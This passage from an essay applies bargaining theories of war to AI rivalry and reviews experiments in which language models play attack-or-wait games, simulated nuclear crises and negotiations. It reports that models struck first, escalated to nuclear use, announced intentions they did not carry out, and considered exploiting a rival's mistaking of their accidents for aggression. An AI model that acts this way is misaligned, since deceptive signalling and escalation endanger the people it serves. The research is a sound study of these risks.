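China might see this combination as a plan to preserve American superiority. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. But in the bargaining model, threatening to hold a rival back also means threatening to shift power against it. China could have a reason to act first if it expected the United States to carry out the threat no matter what China did.

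Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two countries would not need to trust each other's intentions, but each would need to be confident that the other was slowing down too. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let them verify or enforce a limit on AI development.

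Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, proposes that a coalition of states enforce safety and security standards. Its members could impose tariffs, financial restrictions or trade embargoes on a country that broke them. In extreme cases they could threaten action by their security forces. They could also reward compliance with early access to the commercial benefits of AI. Such measures would work best while the coalition was still much stronger than the country it wanted to restrain. A country about to gain a decisive advantage might accept a temporary embargo to get it.

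In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a narrower arrangement, a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. Inspectors could then look for military systems without examining a country's whole AI industry. However, a general-purpose model that improved both weapons and civilian research would be hard to classify, and its civilian use could still speed up development of its successor.

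Two sides could in principle bind themselves to a limit by using programs that read each other's code, but only if each side knew which program the other would run. Human inspectors verifying that a company was waiting before it used a new model would likewise need to see how its researchers worked and what its unreleased models could do. Anthropic withheld much of this kind of evidence from the public version of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. While checking that both sides were slowing down, a Chinese inspector at an American company, or an American inspector at a Chinese one, might learn enough to speed up a rival's research.

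## Are indivisible stakes a separate cause of war?

In the examples so far, A and B could divide the prize however they liked. Suppose instead that the $100 prize is a single object that would be worthless in pieces. At even odds and a cost of $20 each, war is still worth $30 to each side. Whichever side had to go without the object would rather fight, even if it knew everything about its rival.

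This happens only if both sides expect to gain by fighting. If A's chance of winning were 85%, B would expect $15 − $20 = −$5 from a war and would give the object up. But if the cost of fighting fell to $5 for each side, B would expect $10 and fight. Weapons that make war cheaper could therefore turn more of these disputes into wars.

### Why Fearon thinks such stakes are rare

Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can link issues, pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States later bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war that year.

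Fearon reports that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars between their families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In principle, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne could also have taken turns as king. Fearon assumes that nobody suggested this before the Franco-Prussian War because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable in domestic politics. He thinks nationalism has similarly made territory harder to trade.

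*Dividing the Indivisible* (Young 1994) points out that people usually call a thing indivisible when dividing it would destroy much of its value. The remedy is to divide rights over it instead. After the Second World War, the four powers occupying Vienna each ran one sector and governed the centre together through a council with a rotating chair. A dozen or so countries with claims to Antarctica agreed in 1959 to use it only for science. In 1920 several countries accepted Norway's claim to the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen, largely because Norway was closest. Young thinks these countries preferred getting nothing to leaving the dispute open.

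### Powell's lottery

Powell goes further than Fearon, arguing that even if the two sides cannot divide the prize, there is always a settlement both prefer to war, because war is itself a lottery in which both also suffer losses from the fighting.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning an indivisible territory in a war that would destroy a fifth of its value. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of its original value from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they instead draw lots with the same odds, A can expect 0.6 and B can expect 0.4. Any lottery that gives A between a 48% and a 68% chance is better for both than war.

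The argument also covers risk-seeking leaders, whom Fearon had to exclude from his proof. A leader who enjoys gambling can take the same gamble without fighting a war. However, as with a divisible prize, the two sides must roughly agree on the odds.

Whichever side loses the draw gets nothing by accepting the result, whereas by fighting A can expect 0.48 and B can expect 0.32. Either loser would therefore go to war, and both sides know this before the draw. Powell compares the draw to arbitration between two companies, which saves them legal costs only if the loser cannot then go to court. He concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, not a third cause of war.

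### How to avoid creating a loser

Powell's classification is right, but indivisibility still matters because it creates a commitment problem that a divisible prize would not have. If A and B split a territory 60–40, each gets more than it could expect from war, so each has reason to keep the agreement as long as the odds of winning stay the same and neither gains much by striking first. *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* gives two conditions for a peaceful settlement: it must be worth more to both states than war, and their promises not to attack must be credible. A single lottery for the whole territory meets the first condition but not the second.

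Regular payments can meet both. Suppose the territory yields a benefit worth 1 every year, and A holds it but pays B 0.4 a year, keeping 0.6. Both prefer this to war, from which A could expect 0.48 a year and B 0.32. If A stopped paying, B could still attack. A single payment in advance would be less secure, because B could take the money and then attack.

Repeated draws can also work. Suppose A and B draw lots every year for that year's benefit, and the draws end if either side goes to war. A side that loses this year gives up one year's benefit but keeps its chances in later years. With δ again as the weight on next year, B accepts a loss if 0.4δ is at least 0.32, and A accepts one if 0.6δ is at least 0.48. Both conditions require δ to be at least 0.8. More generally, δ must be at least 1 − d, where d is the share of the prize that war destroys.

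This may help explain why lotteries suited the Mafia. A family that lost one construction contract could hope to win the next, whereas a prince who lost a draw for the Spanish throne might not have had a second chance.

### Sacred places and homelands

Several scholars think indivisibility is a more important cause of war than Fearon does. Toft argues in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001) that negotiations between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over its territory and the state considers that territory indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds. Toft tests this by comparing how Moscow dealt with Chechnya, where it fought two wars, and with Tatarstan, where it fought none. She adds in *The Geography of Ethnic Violence* (2010) that concentrated groups defending a homeland often fight to the death, while dispersed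 groups almost never risk violence.

Attitudes to a territory can also harden. Hassner argues in *The Path to Intractability* that as a dispute goes on, people increasingly see the territory as a single whole with clear boundaries, and find it harder to think of a substitute. Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that leaders can cause this unintentionally when they justify their claims in ways that win support at home, because some of these justifications leave them unable to recognise any claim by the other side as legitimate. She thinks Ulster became indivisible in this way during the struggle over Irish self-rule.

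These findings mostly challenge the relevance of Powell's argument, not its logic. They help explain why the two sides reject partition and payments, which leaves them with options much harder to enforce. Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but he denies that this explains why they fight when a lottery would be better for both.

Powell's argument could still fail for sacred stakes if agreeing to a lottery were itself a serious loss. His proof assumes that the two sides care about who gets the territory and how much of it war destroys, but not about how they settle the matter. Suppose each side would feel that drawing lots for a holy city was a betrayal, as bad as losing 0.15 of the city's value. At the original odds, A would then value the lottery at 0.45 and B at 0.25, so both would rather fight. Changing the odds would not help, because the two sides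 would together lose 0.3 by drawing lots and only 0.2 by fighting.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike deciding serious matters by chance. In a survey Young describes about where to put a hazardous waste site in Austria, 62% of respondents considered a lottery inappropriate, but 93% approved of some form of compensation. Young attributes the rarity of high-stakes lotteries to risk aversion. Risk aversion may explain why people prefer compensation to a lottery, but not why they would prefer a war, which is also a gamble. Young's broader claim that people fight over indivisible goods because they feel unjustly treated is a better explanation.

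Even a fair draw can cause resentment. When India and Pakistan divided the property of British India in 1947, an aide to the viceroy tossed a coin for two sets of state carriages, one trimmed in gold and the other in silver. India won the gold set. The aide then considered tossing a coin for the coachman's horn, but he feared the Pakistani representative would lose his temper if India won again, so he kept the horn himself.

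But claims to sacred land may be more flexible than they sound. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis distinguishes sacred land from shrines and holy objects. A shrine has clear boundaries, but people's idea of a sacred land is often abstract and may not match the disputed territory. They can therefore insist that the land is one while accepting its division in practice. Israeli governments proclaimed from 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed its remaining settlers in 2005. The claim was therefore open to change, although these steps did not end the conflict.

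Rivals have also found ways to share sacred places. Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* (2025) examines compromises that reduced conflict in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979. RUSI's *Governing the Sacred* describes sites that different groups use at different times of day. Goddard's later book, *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, reports that confidence in a permanent peace grew after 1998 in Northern Ireland, which many people had considered indivisible.

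### What capable actors could add

AI systems could search through far more combinations of payments and concessions than human diplomats can. They might also identify when money is the wrong thing to offer. Sosis cites research by Ginges and colleagues in which symbolic concessions such as apologies mattered significantly to the parties to a conflict. But a better search would not reveal how much each side valued each issue. Fearon cites a 1992 article by James Morrow, which proposes that states often fail to link issues because of private information.

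Capable actors could also hold a draw that neither side can rig. In the method of Kalai and colleagues, the two sides add their secret numbers. As a safeguard, both sides would publish a scrambled version of their number before either reveals it, which hides the number but lets the other side check later that it has not changed. For the 60–40 lottery, each side could choose a number from 0 to 99, and A would win if the last two digits of the total were below 60. If A chose 37 and B chose 85, the total would be 122, so A would win because the last two digits are 22. If the scrambling is secure, neither side can choose its number in response to the other's. A side with much better codebreakers might be able to cheat, which would be a concern if one side's AI was far ahead.

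The side that reveals its number last can work out the result first. If B goes last and sees that it has lost, it can refuse to reveal its number. The two sides could agree to count a refusal as a loss, but B would still have to accept that rule. Even when the draw is provably fair, the loser can still refuse to hand over the territory.

Joint control avoids choosing a loser, and AI systems could help run it by monitoring the site and settling minor disputes quickly. But it lasts only if neither side would gain by seizing the whole site. AI agents that can bind themselves to a settlement could solve this problem, and they could also make the result of a single lottery draw binding.

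### Is control of superintelligence indivisible?

Sole control of the first superintelligence might seem as indivisible as a throne. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney mentions indivisible stakes but finds them unconvincing as a cause of war, since rivals can usually compromise or draw lots.

The benefits of superintelligence are easier to divide than land. States could share the income in any proportion, and one state could use a medical discovery without leaving less of it for another. Power is the harder problem, because a state with sole control might break its promise to share, as Delaney fears.

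Suppose A and B have even chances in a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, so each expects to get 40% of its original value from fighting. A asks for sole control and promises B half the benefits. If B expects to get nothing if A breaks the promise, it will accept only if it thinks A is at least 80% likely to keep it. If A promised 60% of the benefits, that likelihood would have to be at least two-thirds, and if A promised all of them, at least 40%. B therefore objects because the concession would shift power to A, not because the benefits are indivisible.

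Control may be divisible too. Only one person can normally sit on a throne, but two states can run copies of the same AI system. They could also build one system that acts only with both states' approval, or agree that neither will build it. Copying and joint control would still raise problems of verification and commitment. Copies would not guarantee equal power, because the state with more computing power could run more of them, and a state could defeat joint control by secretly making a copy that it controlled alone.

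Sharing would not satisfy two states that each wanted supremacy over the other. Powell's argument would still apply if both also cared about the damage from war, because both would do better to draw lots for supremacy than to fight for it. The winner might be strong enough to enforce the result once it had its superintelligence. Until then, the loser would know it had lost and could still fight, so it would have a strong reason to attack soon after the draw.

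## How people and current AI systems behave in conflict experiments

Real wars usually have several possible causes, and historians cannot rerun them with one cause removed. In a laboratory game, a researcher can add private information or a commitment problem, keep the other rules the same, and see whether the players fight more often. Political scientists have run such experiments on people for years, and some now use language models as the players.

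### People

Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) tests both of Fearon's main causes of war. Quek randomly varied whether participants faced a commitment problem, caused by a coming shift in power, and whether they had private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference. It could still matter in other settings, because participants facing a shift already had a strong reason to fight.

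Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tests a less intuitive prediction of Powell's model of commitment problems, that caring more about the future can make a preventive war more likely. Tingley could not change how patient his participants were, so he varied the probability that a game would continue for another round, which has the same effect on how much the future is worth. Participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They wasted more of the resource when the game was more likely to continue, and better reasoners would have had the same incentive.

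Tingley and Barbara Walter studied communication in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), using a game in which defenders try to keep challengers out. Threats that cost nothing deterred some challengers in the early rounds, and defenders who had made threats became more eager to fight. In Fearon's model, such talk changes nothing. If people avoid some fights because they take empty threats seriously, players who recognized those threats as empty might fight more.

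### An attack-or-wait game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the temptation to strike first. In each period, two players independently choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each player are attacking a player that waits, lasting peace, mutual attack, and waiting while the other attacks, the same order as in the earlier first-strike example. Both players know this ranking, so neither has private information about its strength or resolve, and they have no prize to divide.

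Four language models each played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320 games. In the baseline, the players did not know how many periods there would be. The other versions allowed messages, added a third player, or told the players the game would last exactly ten periods. The table shows each model's war rate, calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Baseline | With messages | Three players | Known end |
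|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period. GPT-5 typically reasoned that attacking ruled out the worst outcome. Sonnet waited to see whether the other player would cooperate, and the other player always did.

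*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly bad at games that require coordination, although newer reasoning models complicate this finding. GPT-5 clearly does, and it also fought more often than the smaller GPT-5 Mini in every version of the experiment where their rates differed. That is some evidence against better reasoners being more peaceful, but the difference between GPT-5 and Sonnet is much larger and probably reflects how their developers trained them more than how well they reason.

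### Why a known end leads to war

When the players knew there would be ten periods, every game ended in war, including all 20 of Sonnet's. If a player's result depends only on how the game ends, there is a sound argument for attacking. Suppose, as in the earlier first-strike example, that attacking a player that waits is worth 0.55, lasting peace 0.50, mutual attack 0.40, and waiting while the other attacks 0.25.

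1. In period 10, attacking is better whatever the other player does. It gives 0.55 instead of 0.50 if the other waits, and 0.40 instead of 0.25 if the other attacks. Both players will therefore attack if the game gets that far, and each will get 0.40.
2. In period 9, two players that wait can therefore expect only 0.40. Attacking gives 0.55 if the other waits and 0.40 if the other attacks, so both attack.
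3. The same reasoning applies to period 8 and to every earlier period, so both players attack immediately.

Each player gets 0.40 instead of the 0.50 it would have got from peace, and neither has made a mistake. A more intelligent player would reach the same conclusion. Gemini and GPT-5 gave versions of this argument in their recorded reasoning. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in the first period.

However, the prompt does not specify whether each peaceful period adds to a player's score. Sonnet apparently assumed in the baseline that it did, since it described peace as "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes". If peaceful periods do add to the score, the argument fails at the second step. Waiting in period 9 is then worth 0.90 if the other player also waits (0.50 in that period and 0.40 in period 10), compared with 0.55 for attacking and ending the game. Two good reasoners could therefore stay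 at peace for nine periods and fight only in the tenth. A player that expected its rival either to attack in the first period or to wait until the end should attack in the first period only if it was about 97% sure that its rival would.

If the score does not add up this way, attacking is the best choice even when the players don't know when the game will end, and Sonnet's restraint in the baseline was a mistake. Neither reading explains why knowing the end should turn lasting peace into an immediate attack. The models may have applied the standard textbook argument about repeated games without checking whether it fitted a game that stops at the first attack. Better reasoning could have prevented some of these wars, depending on what the rules meant.

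### Messages and a third player

Letting players send messages reduced the number of wars from 52 to 34, although nothing forced them to keep their word. Players could not read each other's messages until the next period, and 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, so most of the reduction must have come from players knowing that they would be able to talk rather than from anything a rival said.

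Only wars in which both players attacked became less common, falling from 27 to 7. Wars in which one player attacked another that was waiting went from 25 to 27. The prospect of talking made some players less likely to attack out of fear, but it did not protect a peaceful player from a rival that had decided to attack.

Adding a third player makes war more likely partly because a single attacker is enough to start one. If two players each independently attack half the time, 75% of their games end in war, which was GPT-5 Mini's baseline rate. With three such players, the rate would be 87.5% without anyone becoming more aggressive. GPT-5 Mini's rate was 95%, or 19 games out of 20, and the difference could be chance. Sonnet's change was clearer, from no wars to six in 20 games. Chupilkin suggests that a third player makes each player feel more vulnerable, and Sonnet's results are the best evidence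 for this.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, uses a much more complex game that does not isolate any single cause. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Some scenarios involved a rising power and a declining one, others involved a fear of being struck first, and 12 of the games had a deadline. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

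Claude tended to go further than it had signalled once a crisis became serious. Gemini's actions matched its signals 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 departed from a signal, it usually did less than it had announced, and rivals came to predict this. But in one game it signalled a series of tactical nuclear strikes shortly before the deadline and then chose them. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats.

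Gemini could not have responded to that signal, because neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. Signals could therefore build or damage a reputation, but they could not give the other side a chance to back down first, as mobilising an army can in a real crisis.

Accidents added some private information. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible could tell that this was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks, including the strikes on Gemini, began as lesser actions that an accident escalated. In other games, models noticed that a rival would probably mistake their accident for deliberate aggression and considered how to exploit this.

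Predicting a rival well did not make a model more peaceful. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate, with an average error of 85 points on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. Against other models, it won all its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. A deadline, like the known end in Chupilkin's game, leaves a player less to gain from future restraint. But the deadlines came with different stories and stakes, so their effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the scenario.

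#### Did credibility speed up conflict?

Payne concludes that conflict accelerated when both sides found each other credible. The evidence is weak, because it comes from three games in which each model played against itself. Two Claude players, which rated each other highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. But two GPT-5.2 players also found each other credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Gemini players did not trust each other and reached the nuclear level fastest, on the first turn.

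What rivals believe a side will do may matter more. GPT-5.2 convinced its rivals that it would show restraint, so they could push further without much fear of retaliation. A side known for carrying out its threats would give them a reason to stop. If AI systems became better at revealing their true resolve, those unwilling to fight might get worse terms, as an irresolute state does in the bargaining model.

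#### Why did nobody make a concession?

In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, the mildest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

The game's design explains much of this. Territory generally goes to the side that takes the more aggressive action, in proportion to the difference between the two actions. One side's gain is the other's loss, and a large enough lead wins the game. Fighting wears down both armies but does not destroy territory, so settling would not save the two sides anything that counts toward the score. In terms of the score, there is therefore no bargaining range. Every game had to have a winner, even the quiet one between the two GPT-5.2 players.

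The scenarios also discouraged compromise. In one, a leader that backed down would lose its allies. In another, whichever side held more territory at the deadline would get the whole mining concession. In a third, the side that hesitated would face annihilation. A human player who took these instructions seriously would also have had little reason to concede anything.

But the scoring is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.2 often held back while it was losing, so it was not simply trying to gain territory, yet it never tried a concession. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result in an older wargame. Models played eight nations over 14 simulated days and could choose from 27 actions, including negotiation, but no model de-escalated over the course of a simulation. To find out whether language models undervalue compromise, researchers would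 need a game in which a settlement leaves both sides with more points than a war.

### Nuclear decisions without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis, with no opponent to play against. The answers show what the models recommend when they are not trying to win a game, but they do not test any cause of war.

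The models seem much more cautious here than in Payne's games, 95% of which included tactical nuclear use. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Gemini recommended no escalation 58% of the time. It also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model did, but only 1.9% of the time.

Part of that gap arises because the rate is per answer in one study and per game in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. A 1.9% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in about 45% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the competition, the scoring, the pressure of the scenarios and differences between model versions.

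Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about threats to the state's survival and possible nuclear strikes made three models more likely to choose those options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's simulations were in English, and that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. With this much variation, 21 games are too few to establish how a model usually behaves in a crisis.

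### Do stronger models bargain better with private information?

The most direct evidence on reasoning ability comes from a business negotiation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a seller and a buyer negotiate how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, while the seller knew only that each was equally likely. A buyer with high demand could therefore gain by pretending demand was low. The contract took effect once both sides agreed, so neither had to worry that the other would break it. The design therefore isolates private information and the incentive to misrepresent it.

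As in the bargaining model of war, some deal was always better for both sides than no deal. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and got nothing if they failed to agree. Each further round reduced the value of a deal to each side by 10% to 60%, depending on how patient the experiment made that side.

Liang and Xu compared three tiers of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The top tier included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the bottom tier consisted of older models such as GPT-4o mini. The table shows the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, along with what ideally rational players would achieve.

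| Players | Failed deals | Average rounds | Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | Share left after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 0.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 0.1% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Bottom tier | 3.2% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Ideal players | 0.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Stronger models lost less to failed deals and bad terms, but more to delay. Delay reduced gains by about 34 percentage points for the top tier and 26 for the bottom tier. These effects almost cancelled out, so both tiers ended up with about 65% of the possible gains.

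This supports part of the optimistic view. The strongest models always found a deal and never accepted one that would lose them money. The weakest tier accepted losing deals in 19.2% of negotiations, and most of these were made by its two models without built-in reasoning. However, capability does not guarantee good results, as Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes in *Who Should Know What?* showed.

Ideal players would have lost only 3.6% of the possible gains, because private information sometimes forces them into a second round. The models lost 33.8% on average. Better bargaining could therefore, in principle, have avoided most of their loss. Liang and Xu also cite experiments in which people with private information reached agreement often and with little delay.

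The top tier's delays were partly a way of getting better terms. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the gains when it sold to the weaker GPT-5 Mini, which kept only about 48% when they swapped roles. GPT-5.2 did better by holding out longer, with an average of 2.46 rounds compared with 2.03. As in the model where A does not know B's cost of war, tougher bargaining can get one side a better deal even if it wastes more overall.

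Differences between companies also make the tiers hard to compare. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash settled quickly and kept 79.3% of the possible gains after losses from delay, more than any other model. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took the most rounds and kept only 50.8%, less than any model in the bottom tier.

Changing how much one model reasons avoids this problem. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. With more effort, it reached agreement sooner and lost less to delay, while the rate of agreement and the division of the gains did not change significantly. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning itself reduces waste. But it comes from a single model that already reached a deal every time, so extra reasoning had no failed deals to prevent.

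The penalty for delay is also partly artificial. Language models can exchange offers in seconds, so several extra rounds might cost a real company almost nothing. Liang and Xu treat the reductions as a stress test. Without a penalty for delay, the top tier would clearly do best. In a military crisis, a few more rounds could be harmless if both sides were waiting, but very damaging if they were already fighting.

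A failed deal in this experiment is also much less dangerous than a war. It leaves both sides with nothing, so neither can win the whole prize by refusing, whereas a state that expects to win a war may find refusal much more attractive. The top tier's perfect record of agreement is therefore encouraging for trade between AI agents, but weak evidence that the same models would avoid a war.

### Tools that the players did not have

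None of these experiments let players prove private facts or bind themselves to a conditional policy. In Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 proposed that any player planning to attack should announce it one period in advance. If both players could have bound themselves to this rule, neither would have had to fear a surprise attack. But the game had no way to enforce the rule, so a player could agree to it and still attack without warning.

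In Payne's game, a player whose action accidentally became more extreme could say so, but its rival could not check. If the game had provided proof of accidents, innocent players could have shown it, and rivals would have had reason to suspect that a player who showed none had escalated deliberately. Proof of low demand would likewise have removed the private information in Liang and Xu's negotiations, but the models might still have wasted several rounds haggling over the price.

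The experiments with programs that read each other come closer to binding commitment, but only because the organisers enforce it. Chupilkin suggests that future games include private information, changes in power, and institutions that can verify or enforce commitments. Researchers could then give weak and strong models the same tools, or give one model better tools without changing how well it reasons. Such games could also show whether stronger models would use binding commitments to make peace or to move first with a demand their rival could not refuse.
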